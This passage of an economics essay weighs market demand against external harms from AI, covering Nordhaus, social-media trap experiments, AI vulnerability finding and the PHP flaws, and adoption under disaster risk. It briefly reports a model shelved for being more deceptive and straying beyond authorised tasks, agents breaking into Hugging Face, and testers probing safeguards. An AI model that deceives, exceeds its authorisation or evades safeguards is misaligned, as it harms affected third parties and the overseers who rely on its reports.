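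Nordhaus's 2.2% is the share of the benefit that companies capture as profit above a normal return. Most revenue goes to cover costs, so it would be a mistake to estimate the benefit of AI by treating AI companies' revenue as 2.2% of it. A company that recovered all its research spending and earned an ordinary return would have captured nothing by Nordhaus's definition. Brynjolfsson and colleagues round his figure up to 3% and call their result consistent with it, but they compare surplus with revenue, not profit.

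Nordhaus's estimate is also an average for a whole economy over half a century. He notes that drug companies seem to keep much more of the value they create. AI companies could keep a small or large share, but users can easily switch between chatbots, which suggests that the companies will struggle to keep a large one. Nordhaus expected the internet companies of the late 1990s to have the same difficulty, because information is cheap to copy. He calculated that a $5.8 trillion increase in their market value would make sense if they could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations, compared with $410 billion if they kept 7%.

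### Andreessen's 50 to 1

Supporters of free markets took up the finding quickly. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) presented it as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation. The finding's most prominent use in the debate over AI is in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where the investor Marc Andreessen writes that creators of technology capture about 2% of its economic value and the other 98% goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", and ends the passage with "QED". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still promotes the essay. In January 2026, the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation in which the two men answered questions about the essay.

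A company decides what to build based on what it can earn. If it keeps only a small part of the benefit, it will neglect some projects that would be worth far more to society than they cost. A government that judged AI by the companies' profits would undervalue it in the same way, and might give up enormous benefits to avoid a modest risk.

But the ratio compares two groups' shares of the benefits and leaves out the costs. Suppose an invention brings $100 of benefits, of which the maker keeps $2. It might also do $10 of harm to bystanders, or $1,000. The ratio is about 50 to 1 in both cases, but in the second the harm far exceeds the benefits. Nordhaus could not have told the two cases apart, because he measured gains by productivity. A factory that cut its costs by dumping waste into a river would have counted as more productive, and the saving would have counted as a benefit to society.

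Such costs were large in the period he studied. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* (Muller, 2019) estimates that damage from air pollution amounted to roughly 30% of American output in the years after the Second World War and fell below 10% by 2016. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) found that several industries, including coal- and oil-fired power, caused air pollution damage that exceeded the value they added to the economy. For coal-fired power, the damage was between 0.8 and 5.6 times the value added, according to a review of the article on the blog The Pea Soup (2011). The reviewer rightly adds that this doesn't mean the industry should not exist. If power companies had to pay for the damage, they would pollute less and charge more, and customers would still want electricity. Likewise, a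 large external cost from AI would be a reason to try reducing the risk before considering whether to abandon the technology.

Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2018) describes their work as addressing opposite market failures. Romer studied the benefits of new ideas as they spread, and Nordhaus studied the harm from greenhouse gases. The academy says the outcome will fall short in both cases unless governments intervene well. Nordhaus recommends applying Pigou's remedy to emissions through a carbon tax. Andreessen names Nordhaus as a patron saint of techno-optimism, but treats "existential risk" and "sustainability" as slogans of a campaign against technology.

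Andreessen could accept all of this and appeal to history instead. Even after subtracting pollution damage, Americans are far richer than they were in 1948, largely because of new technology. People have often predicted ruin from inventions that turned out well. This is a strong reason to welcome most new technology, though the improvement did not come from the market alone. Muller finds that output minus pollution damage grew more slowly than output until the Clean Air Act of 1970, and faster afterwards. In a reply to the manifesto, the economist Joshua Gans argues that technology has always progressed through people confronting what is wrong with it, and that a society of only optimists would probably progress less.

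History is a poorer guide to catastrophic risk. Nordhaus's data come from a country that had no growth-ending catastrophe in the second half of the twentieth century. A nuclear war in 1962 would have changed his totals drastically, but they do not account for the risk of one.

Andreessen also argues that any slowing of AI will cost lives, because AI could help to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. If that is true, those lives belong in the comparison as much as the risk does. The Stanford survey can hardly have captured them, since someone deciding whether to go without a chatbot for a month has no reason to think about a cancer drug that AI might help to discover in ten years. To make this case, a defender would need medical evidence about how many deaths AI could prevent, how soon, and how many of those deaths could be prevented only with more dangerous models than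 the ones people already have.

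## The TikTok and Instagram experiment: when users would prefer that a product did not exist

The Stanford economists asked people what they would need to give up AI while everyone else kept it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students a similar question about TikTok and Instagram, then asked how much they would value everyone on campus leaving together. Most users wanted money to leave on their own, but many would have paid for everyone to leave. They knew the apps well and could delete them at any time. So even when customers are informed and free to refuse, as premise 2 requires, their demand may not show that they are better off because the product exists.

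### Leaving alone and leaving together

In the summer of 2023, the economists recruited undergraduates through College Pulse, a company that surveys students. They kept 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram. Another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps, for comparison.

Each student with an account first chose between keeping it and deactivating it for four weeks in return for a sum of money. The offers rose after a refusal and fell after an acceptance until they had narrowed the student's price to a $20 range. To give the answers real consequences, the economists said they would pick one student at each university and draw a sum at random. If the sum was above the student's price, the student would deactivate the account, prove it with screenshots and receive the whole sum. If it was below, nothing would happen. As in the PRISM-X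 experiment, students did best by answering truthfully.

The students then considered a much larger deactivation, which would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up. In one version, the economists would pay every participating student, and each user named a price for leaving under those conditions. In the other, one randomly chosen student would decide for everyone, and the economists would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss. Students who wanted everyone to leave had to say how much money they would turn down to make it happen.

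| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| User leaves when others are offered money to leave too | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves together: users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves together: non-users | would pay $65 | would pay $39 |

These are the published figures, which differ slightly from those in a 2023 draft. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave the platform, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The average for Instagram is still negative because the users who wanted it gone felt more strongly than those who wanted it to stay.

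Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. When the researchers asked such users why they stayed, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of those on TikTok mentioned addiction, which is a different problem and could affect someone with no friends on the app.

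### Why the two measures have opposite signs

Suppose a free app appears, and Ana joins before her friend Ben. Using it without him is worth $5 to her. Ben now misses jokes and plans, which is as bad for him as losing $40, so he joins too. They then scroll instead of meeting, and each is $10 worse off than before the app existed.

If an economist asks Ana how much money she would need to leave while Ben stays, she says $30, because leaving would take her from $10 below her starting point to $40 below it. Ben says the same, so the standard consumer surplus is $60. But each of them has lost $10, so total welfare is −$20. Neither will leave without the other, though each would pay up to $10 for both to leave.

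The standard measure compares using the app with being left out, whereas total welfare compares it with a world without the app. The two are related as follows:

standard surplus = value of the app existing − value of being left out

For Ana, that is $30 = −$10 − (−$40). The same formula implies that the average TikTok user in the experiment expected being left out to be as bad as losing $79. Actual non-users put the harm to themselves at $65. A lower figure makes sense, since people who mind being left out are more likely to join.

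Traps also give companies a poor incentive. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. One of the paper's examples is TikTok hiding comments from people without accounts. If such a feature brought in revenue, it would count as value delivered under Friar's principle.

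### Doubts about the experiment

Students might have wanted TikTok and Instagram gone because they dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. The study tested this with map apps. Students valued map apps less when everyone would lose them, so such dislike may explain part of the result, but the average value stayed clearly positive, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

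The sample is a bigger concern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Instagram's average of −$6 could easily become positive in a representative sample. The TikTok average is further below zero, but it also comes from students considering a four-week break during the summer holidays.

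The large deactivation never happened, because the economists did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. They admit that their wording may have come close to deception. Students in the Instagram group had estimated, on average, about a 45% chance that the deactivation would happen, so most of them probably took the question seriously.

### Buying AI because others do

Most people don't use chatbots to stay in touch with friends, but there may still be defensive demand for them, which comes from people who buy a product to avoid falling behind others who have it. A student may pay for a chatbot because classmates are handing in polished essays, and a law firm may pay because a competitor drafts contracts in half the time.

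Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with chatbots, offering users real money for everyone to give them up. The closest study is *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026). In its main experiments, about 2,000 parents of teenagers bid for a three-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude Pro, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Parents bid over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI than if 20% did.

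Some of the parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20% lower on a later reasoning test taken without AI. Reading this changed their beliefs about AI and raised the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use it from 44% to 57%, but it had almost no effect on their bids. Further experiments found little evidence that parents bid more because they took other families' use as a sign of quality. When parents learned that more teenagers used AI, they did not rate the product more highly or become less keen on a ban.

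The study is clearer evidence of defensive demand than of a trap, because real money was at stake in the bids but not in the question about a ban. Without the warning, fewer than half of the parents wanted AI out of schools. In a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *It's not just you*, 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, but no money was at stake there either.

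The same researchers suggest that companies may overinvest in AI for fear of falling behind, though they did not test this. Such defensive buying can still benefit customers. Suppose two accountancy firms each pay $10,000 for an AI system that saves them $30,000, and competition then forces each to cut its fees by $20,000. Neither firm is better off, and neither can afford to cancel, but their clients gain $40,000 in total. There is no such gain when students use AI to compete for a fixed number of university places. Defensive buying is therefore a stronger objection to counting school subscriptions as value than to counting business sales.

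### Theories of how AI could leave everyone worse off

Several theorists have modelled how people could each use AI sensibly and still end up worse off as a group, but their models do not measure whether this has happened.

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) models programmers who can put their questions to a chatbot or to a human forum such as Stack Overflow. The forum becomes less useful as people leave it, and the chatbot becomes outdated unless its owner pays to retrain it. Once the forum has emptied, the owner can retrain rarely and still keep most of the users. The paper proves that users can then be worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. But in its worked example, the owner maximises revenue by retraining in 7 of 20 rounds, and users still do better than with the forum alone.

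A second model concerns model collapse, the loss of quality that can occur when developers train AI on the output of earlier AI. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) consider pairs of people working on a joint product. In one of their numerical examples, doing your share yourself takes 2 units of effort and gives each partner 2.25 units of benefit, so if both partners do their own work, each gets a net benefit of 2.5. Having AI do your share takes only 1.5 units of effort and at first gives the same benefit, so people switch. As they switch, the AI gets worse, until using it is no better for the user than doing the work. By then half the population uses AI, and the average net benefit has fallen to 2.25, because each user saves effort but passes half of the loss in quality on to a partner.

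This result depends on severe model collapse. Without any collapse, AI is either harmless or beneficial in the model. Real AI systems have so far improved while their use has grown.

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary paper, models defensive demand more directly. In its model, workers suffer if they produce less than average, and anyone who relies on AI raises the average that others have to match. As a result, they all use more AI than they would if they decided together, and their skills decay. In a related model from *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025), access to AI can lead team members to contribute less, which reduces their shared benefit.

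### The productive uses of AI

AI has large productive uses that TikTok lacks, so the experiment may not come out the same way for AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of 5,119 American adults, 30% thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Since 49% used chatbots, about six in ten users reported a productivity benefit. Only 4% of adults used them for companionship.

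This makes a chatbot look more like a map app than like Instagram. Workers may misjudge their own productivity, and some of their gains may leave colleagues worse off. Still, the average user today would probably want to be paid to give up chatbots, even if everyone else gave them up too.

The answer could be different for the next model. Bursztyn and colleagues also surveyed 500 Americans about other products, with no payment tied to their answers. Among iPhone owners, 91% would have preferred Apple to release a new iPhone every other year instead of every year. People can like a product and still want new versions less often, and premise 4 has to justify the new versions of AI.

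### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff offers another explanation of why people might use AI and still want its development to slow down. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they think is right as citizens. His best-known example is Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. When Sagoff asked his students about visiting, few wanted to see the wilderness, but the resort appealed to many. He then asked whether the government should have approved the plan, and nearly all said no.

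Sagoff didn't think the students were confused, because they had first said what they would enjoy and then what they thought the country should do with its wild places. In his view, economists make a category mistake when they treat the second answer as another want and ask how much people would pay to satisfy it. A judgement about public policy rests on reasons that other people can dispute, and the wealth of the person who holds it makes it no better or worse.

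Elizabeth Anderson develops a similar idea in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways, such as by using, respecting or loving them, and that markets suit only things properly valued for use. A dissatisfied customer can leave without giving a reason, but citizens making a decision together need to persuade one another. Anderson objects to using the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs to put a price on life. Many take these jobs to support their families and would reject the idea that they had sold their safety.

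Unlike Ana, who always wants to be as well off as possible and would gain if the app disappeared, Sagoff's students opposed a resort that many of them would have enjoyed. Likewise, even if every user gained from chatbots, some might reasonably vote to slow chatbot development for the sake of other people.

### Polls on the pace of AI

Use of AI and unease about it are both widespread. In the February 2026 Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. Yet 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Even if everyone in that 2% used chatbots, they would make up about 4% of users.

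British attitudes are similarly mixed. In April, 48% of people told King's College London that they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, while 43% expected to use AI in future and 26% did not. Young Americans are among the heaviest users, but they are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, particularly young adults, had become less positive about AI this year.

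These answers weaken the claim that customers are asking for faster progress. Companies can point to demand for each new model after its release, but very few people say they want models to arrive sooner. The answers are not estimates of catastrophic risk, however, because people may think AI is moving too fast for other reasons, such as their privacy or jobs.

Many economists would trust the sales more than the polls, because people give up money to buy a subscription but give up nothing when they tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Pew did not ask people whether they would accept a later cancer drug or a worse coding assistant in exchange for a slower pace. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a more general version of this point in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). One vote almost never decides an election, so people lose almost nothing by holding a mistaken political opinion,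 and they keep opinions that they would reconsider if holding them meant giving something up.

This is a good reason not to read the polls as a considered choice to slow down, but we can't infer a user's view of the pace from a purchase either. A user who cancels a subscription loses all its benefits and slows AI by an amount too small to notice. So someone who thinks development is much too fast has almost as much reason to keep paying as someone who thinks it is too slow.

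The TikTok experiment partly tested whether people stand by their opinions when doing so costs them money, because students had to turn down money to have everyone leave. Those who said they would prefer a world without the platform also tended to give up more money to be rid of it. Fewer TikTok users said they preferred a world without TikTok (33%) than would have paid for everyone on campus to leave it for four weeks (60%), though those are different questions. Each student also had only a small chance of being the one who decided, so Caplan could fairly say that the cost was still low.

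People who want everyone to leave may also stay if they expect others to stay. After Australia banned children under 16 from social media, about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Young teenagers would have considered complying worthwhile only if about two-thirds had complied. A limit on the pace of frontier AI would not need a billion users to cooperate, because only a few companies build the models.

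## AI that finds software flaws: one price for helpful and harmful uses

A customer who asks a frontier model to find weak points in a program may want to repair them or to break in, and the few companies that build these models charge the same rate for both. They charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In June 2026, Anthropic set the price of its strongest models at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written.

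Suppose a maker of hospital software and a criminal each spend $50 on an AI model that finds software flaws. The software maker finds and repairs a flaw in its own product, which saves hospitals $100,000. The criminal finds a flaw in another product and extorts $20,000 from a hospital, which spends another $80,000 restoring its systems. The AI developer earns $50 from each customer. Willingness to pay doesn't distinguish the helpful use from the harmful one either. The criminal might pay up to $20,000 for the model, and the software maker might pay less, because it can't easily charge hospitals for the losses it prevents.

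Criminals are presumably a small part of the market, so their payments hardly inflate AI revenue. But they can do far more damage than the amount they pay would suggest.

### How a general-purpose technology spreads its benefits

The best argument that the market undervalues AI comes from the theory of general-purpose technologies, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), a working paper that became a journal article in 1995. In their account, many industries use these technologies, the technologies keep improving, and each improvement makes it more worthwhile for those industries to innovate as well.

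The electric motor had all three. It supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century and more than 80% by 1930. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so factories had to group their machines around it. Electric motors made power cheaper, and small ones also let factories put each machine wherever the work required.

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a single maker chooses the quality of the technology, z, and each user industry chooses how far to develop its own technology, T. If π is the industry's payoff before research costs, the third feature means that:

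∂²π / ∂z∂T > 0

A better motor raises the return on redesigning the factory. Better factories in turn buy more motors, which gives the maker a reason to improve them.

Both sides still innovate too little, because they have to share the gains. Suppose the maker receives 30% of the gains from any improvement and the users keep 70%. A user won't spend $80 on a redesign worth $100, because it would keep only $70, and the maker won't spend $40 on a better motor worth $100, because it would keep only $30. Changing the split would encourage one side to innovate but discourage the other. Users also have no reason to consider how their purchases help other users. For example, a car factory that buys more motors gives the maker a reason to improve them, which helps textile mills.

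Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that ordinary buying and selling produces "too little, too late" innovation. Their proof assumes that the maker's share of the gains does not rise with quality, which they consider plausible. Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the benefit is consistent with this conclusion, and the theory also explains why their customers innovate too little. If AI works like the electric motor, today's revenue is a sign of how much more the world could gain from it.

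### The same argument applied to harms

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg keep their model simple by assuming that whatever raises a user industry's payoff also raises society's gain. The assumption is reasonable for car factories and textile mills, but it rules out an industry that profits by hurting other people.

Cybercrime is such an industry, and it fits the three features well. Criminals can use a capable model against almost any organisation that runs software. They benefit as the model improves, which also raises the return on their own tools and skills. Their victims have no part in the sale, so the price doesn't count the harm to them. Companies develop too much of the technology when such harms are left out and too little when benefits are, and revenue doesn't show which effect is larger.

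### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It decided not to put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

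The early results show how widely one model's benefits can spread. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One was in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use, and could have let a criminal set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The owners of those devices are safer now, though most have probably never heard of Mythos.

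Even this entirely helpful use burdened outsiders. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use free of charge and which often depend on volunteers. By late May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Repairs took about two weeks on average, and more were on the way, because the usual 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it had not yet run out. Accurate reports benefit the public, but they also add work for volunteers who may already have full-time jobs. Several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

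The evidence is less clear on how much of this depended on a leap in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, combined about 15 tests that mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a step up from earlier models.

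Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is mixed. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI notes that spending on the search had also risen sharply, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearest advantages were wasting less of people's time on false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

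How people discovered the leap matters more to the market justification than its size. They ran tests and counted flaws. They could not have learned of it from sales, since the model was not on general sale, and the price later fell as hacking ability rose. After the free credits, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, was modestly better at hacking and cost 60% less.

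### The PHP repairs

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. On October 21, its developers released emergency fixes for two old flaws that could let an outsider take control of a web server without a password. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that researchers at the security firm Calif had found the flaws in August with help from an AI model, although a person decided where to look. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that, according to researchers at another firm, Wiz, showing how to exploit the flaws had been at the edge of human ability, and frontier AI had made it substantially easier.

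The developers had planned an orderly release, but details leaked two days early. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't repair immediately. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline, as did the Australian agency whose website carried the official advice. Government, health and education sites across Europe also shut down for a time, according to TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes as some of the world's biggest websites say*.

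The repair work fell on people who had no say in any sale of AI. In The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, the director of the foundation that supports PHP says it depends on donations and has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Some of them worked through weekends and around the clock. The French company OVHcloud, which hosts more than six million websites, had to repair 5,000 servers. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how its staff wrote fixes for eight old versions of PHP that had no official one. Some of these organisations surely buy AI products, but they would have faced the same work even if they had never bought any.

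A defender of AI can answer that the repairs were worth it. The AI did not create the flaws, and everyone who installed the fixes is safer without paying for the search. Someone else would probably have found the flaws anyway. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, says that a second team found them independently within the same month. Criminals might have found them next, and they would not have disclosed them.

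The damage was also smaller than many people had feared. About three weeks after the fixes, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts told ITPro that the threat had been overblown. They may be right, but nobody can be sure, because attackers could use the flaws to copy passwords and leave little trace. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start*, stolen logins are often passed between several people before anyone uses them. By then the victim has closed the original case and doesn't connect it to the use of the stolen logins.

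Even a complete record of the break-ins would not show how much of the harm to attribute to AI. Somebody leaked the details of the flaw. PHP's developers had known of the underlying problem since 2024, but work on it kept stalling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received normal support. A tax on AI use, or a rule making AI developers liable for misuse, would have to separate the model's contribution from the leak, the stalled work and the outdated software.

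Developers also have to patch repeatedly. Less than a month later, PHP's developers released another set of urgent fixes for 18 catalogued security flaws and more than 100 other bugs in the newest version, as Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws across all* reports. The project now receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, but the number of people checking them has not doubled.

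### How fast to adopt a technology that may do lasting harm

When nobody yet knows how harmful a technology will be, society can adopt it slowly and see what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology is.

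Their planner, who cares about society as a whole, switches a sector when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. In the version they use for their numerical example, the condition is:

N − O > μλη × [O / (r − g) + (d − 1)N / (r − h)]

N is the sector's output with the new technology and grows at rate h, while O is its output with the old technology and grows at rate g. μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, d is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and r is the planner's discount rate. The bracket is the old output the sector would permanently lose plus the damage it would keep doing, minus what it produces.

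Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability of one, so more sectors should switch. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster. If one were coming, it would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that had switched would be unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology grows at 2% a year, the new one at either 2.6% or 3.8%, and the discount rate is 4%.

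They then let private firms choose, counting only the damage they would suffer themselves. In the example this is the square root of the full multiple, so a firm whose technology would do damage worth four times its output bears only twice its output. The formula gives these shares of the economy using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Best share, 2.6% growth | Firms' choice, 2.6% growth | Best share, 3.8% growth | Firms' choice, 3.8% growth |
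|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

Firms adopt too fast at either growth rate, as expected when they ignore part of the damage. Surprisingly, in this model a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly after the first couple of decades, even though rapid improvement is what draws customers to AI. The technology's potential damage also grows faster, and because so much of its benefit lies in the distant future, a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little of that benefit.

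Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A single tax rate can slow adoption in every sector but can't change the order. They suggest taxes that differ by sector or, if those are impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, uses a different model and finds instead that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance.

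The dates in the table aren't forecasts. The result about faster growth depends on damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours more adoption, although a gradual start is still best. In the model, people also learn about the danger at the same speed however few of them use the technology. If they learn mainly through use, as OpenAI argues, they learn less by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman say that experiments in a few sectors might make sense in that case. They add that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. Their planner also decides for everyone, whereas a company that waits may see a rival go ahead.

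Project Glasswing resembled this kind of gradual adoption, with defenders getting access first. But defenders used the delay to repair software, a benefit the model leaves out. Anthropic also expected other companies to build similar AI systems soon, so the delay could last months rather than decades.

### Decisions to hold a model back

On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public, but it released one eighteen days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had changed course.

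The public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Separate AI systems check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way round the safeguards and didn't find one, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Only approved defenders received Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted.

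Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, about twice the price of Anthropic's previous flagship, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Customers therefore pay more for a more capable model, but nothing extra for one that will help with hacking. Anthropic controls the hacking risk by checking who the customer is, and in October it expanded the scheme to three levels of access for security professionals.

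OpenAI held back a model for a different reason. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

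Both companies gave up sales, though it is hard to say how much they lost. Their decisions are evidence against some critics' claim that AI companies will release anything that sells.

Defenders of the market justification also have to explain why demand played no part in the warning. Anthropic's staff saw what Mythos Preview could do to other people's software, and OpenAI's staff saw how GPT-6.1 behaved in tests. If they had considered only what customers would pay, they would have had every reason to go ahead.

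Sceptics doubt that caution was the whole motive. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it, particularly when outsiders can't check the claim. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who made this complaint and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden." The free credits introduced some of the world's largest technology companies to a product they would later have to pay for. Anthropic may also have been short of computing capacity. When Fable 5 came out, the company limited its use on subscription plans until it had enough. If capacity was already short in April, Anthropic would have lost little revenue by keeping an even more expensive model off the market.

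OpenAI had its own reasons to look careful. It shelved GPT-6.1 two months after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and soon after a lawsuit over the breach. Releasing a model that went beyond its instructions could have ruined the company's reputation.

These motives are compatible with real concern, and the flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired stay repaired whatever Anthropic's reasons were. But the motives affect how far the public can rely on such restraint. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a company that fears for its reputation bears more of the damage itself, so it waits longer. If others would bear the rest of the damage, the company in the model still doesn't wait as long as it should.

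The companies also made these decisions themselves. Anthropic discussed Mythos with American officials, but it chose the partners, designed the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. The hospitals, police forces and volunteer programmers who would have dealt with the consequences of a worse decision had no say in either case.

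## Nuclear power and the legal cap on accident liability

Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. American power companies had the same problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to build nuclear reactors. Customers would buy the electricity, but a bad enough accident could bankrupt any company involved. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act, which limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident.

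The industry that grew up under the Act is valuable. The country's 94 reactors generate about 20% of its electricity while emitting little greenhouse gas or other pollution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

### Why insurers held back

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that nuclear insurers had to set premiums by judgement instead of statistics. This was because they had no record of serious accidents and only a few reactors to insure, whereas car insurers know roughly how many crashes to expect each year and what they will cost, and spread the cost over millions of drivers. The worst nuclear accident was very unlikely, but it could cost more than insurers had ever paid.

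In 1956 insurers formed a pool to share the risk among many companies, and offered $60 million of cover. No other American industry had ever been able to get more than $15 million. But a severe accident could cost far more than $60 million. Power companies and their suppliers, including General Electric, indicated to Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless the law limited their liability.

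### What the Act did

The 1957 Act required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance they could get, which was $60 million. If an accident did more damage than that, the federal government would pay up to another $500 million. The Act capped the industry's liability at the total of $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 prices, however great the damage.

In return, victims can claim from the reactor's operator without working out which supplier was at fault. Since 1966, the law has also let victims of a severe release claim without proving that anyone was at fault. They have to show only that the radiation caused their injury or damage, and what it cost them.

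In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with a second pool, paid for by the reactor operators. If the damages from an accident at any plant exceed the private insurance, every operator pays an equal share for each of its reactors, at first up to $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in 1982, the operators' pool reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this covered the full $560 million, and the government no longer had to cover large reactors.

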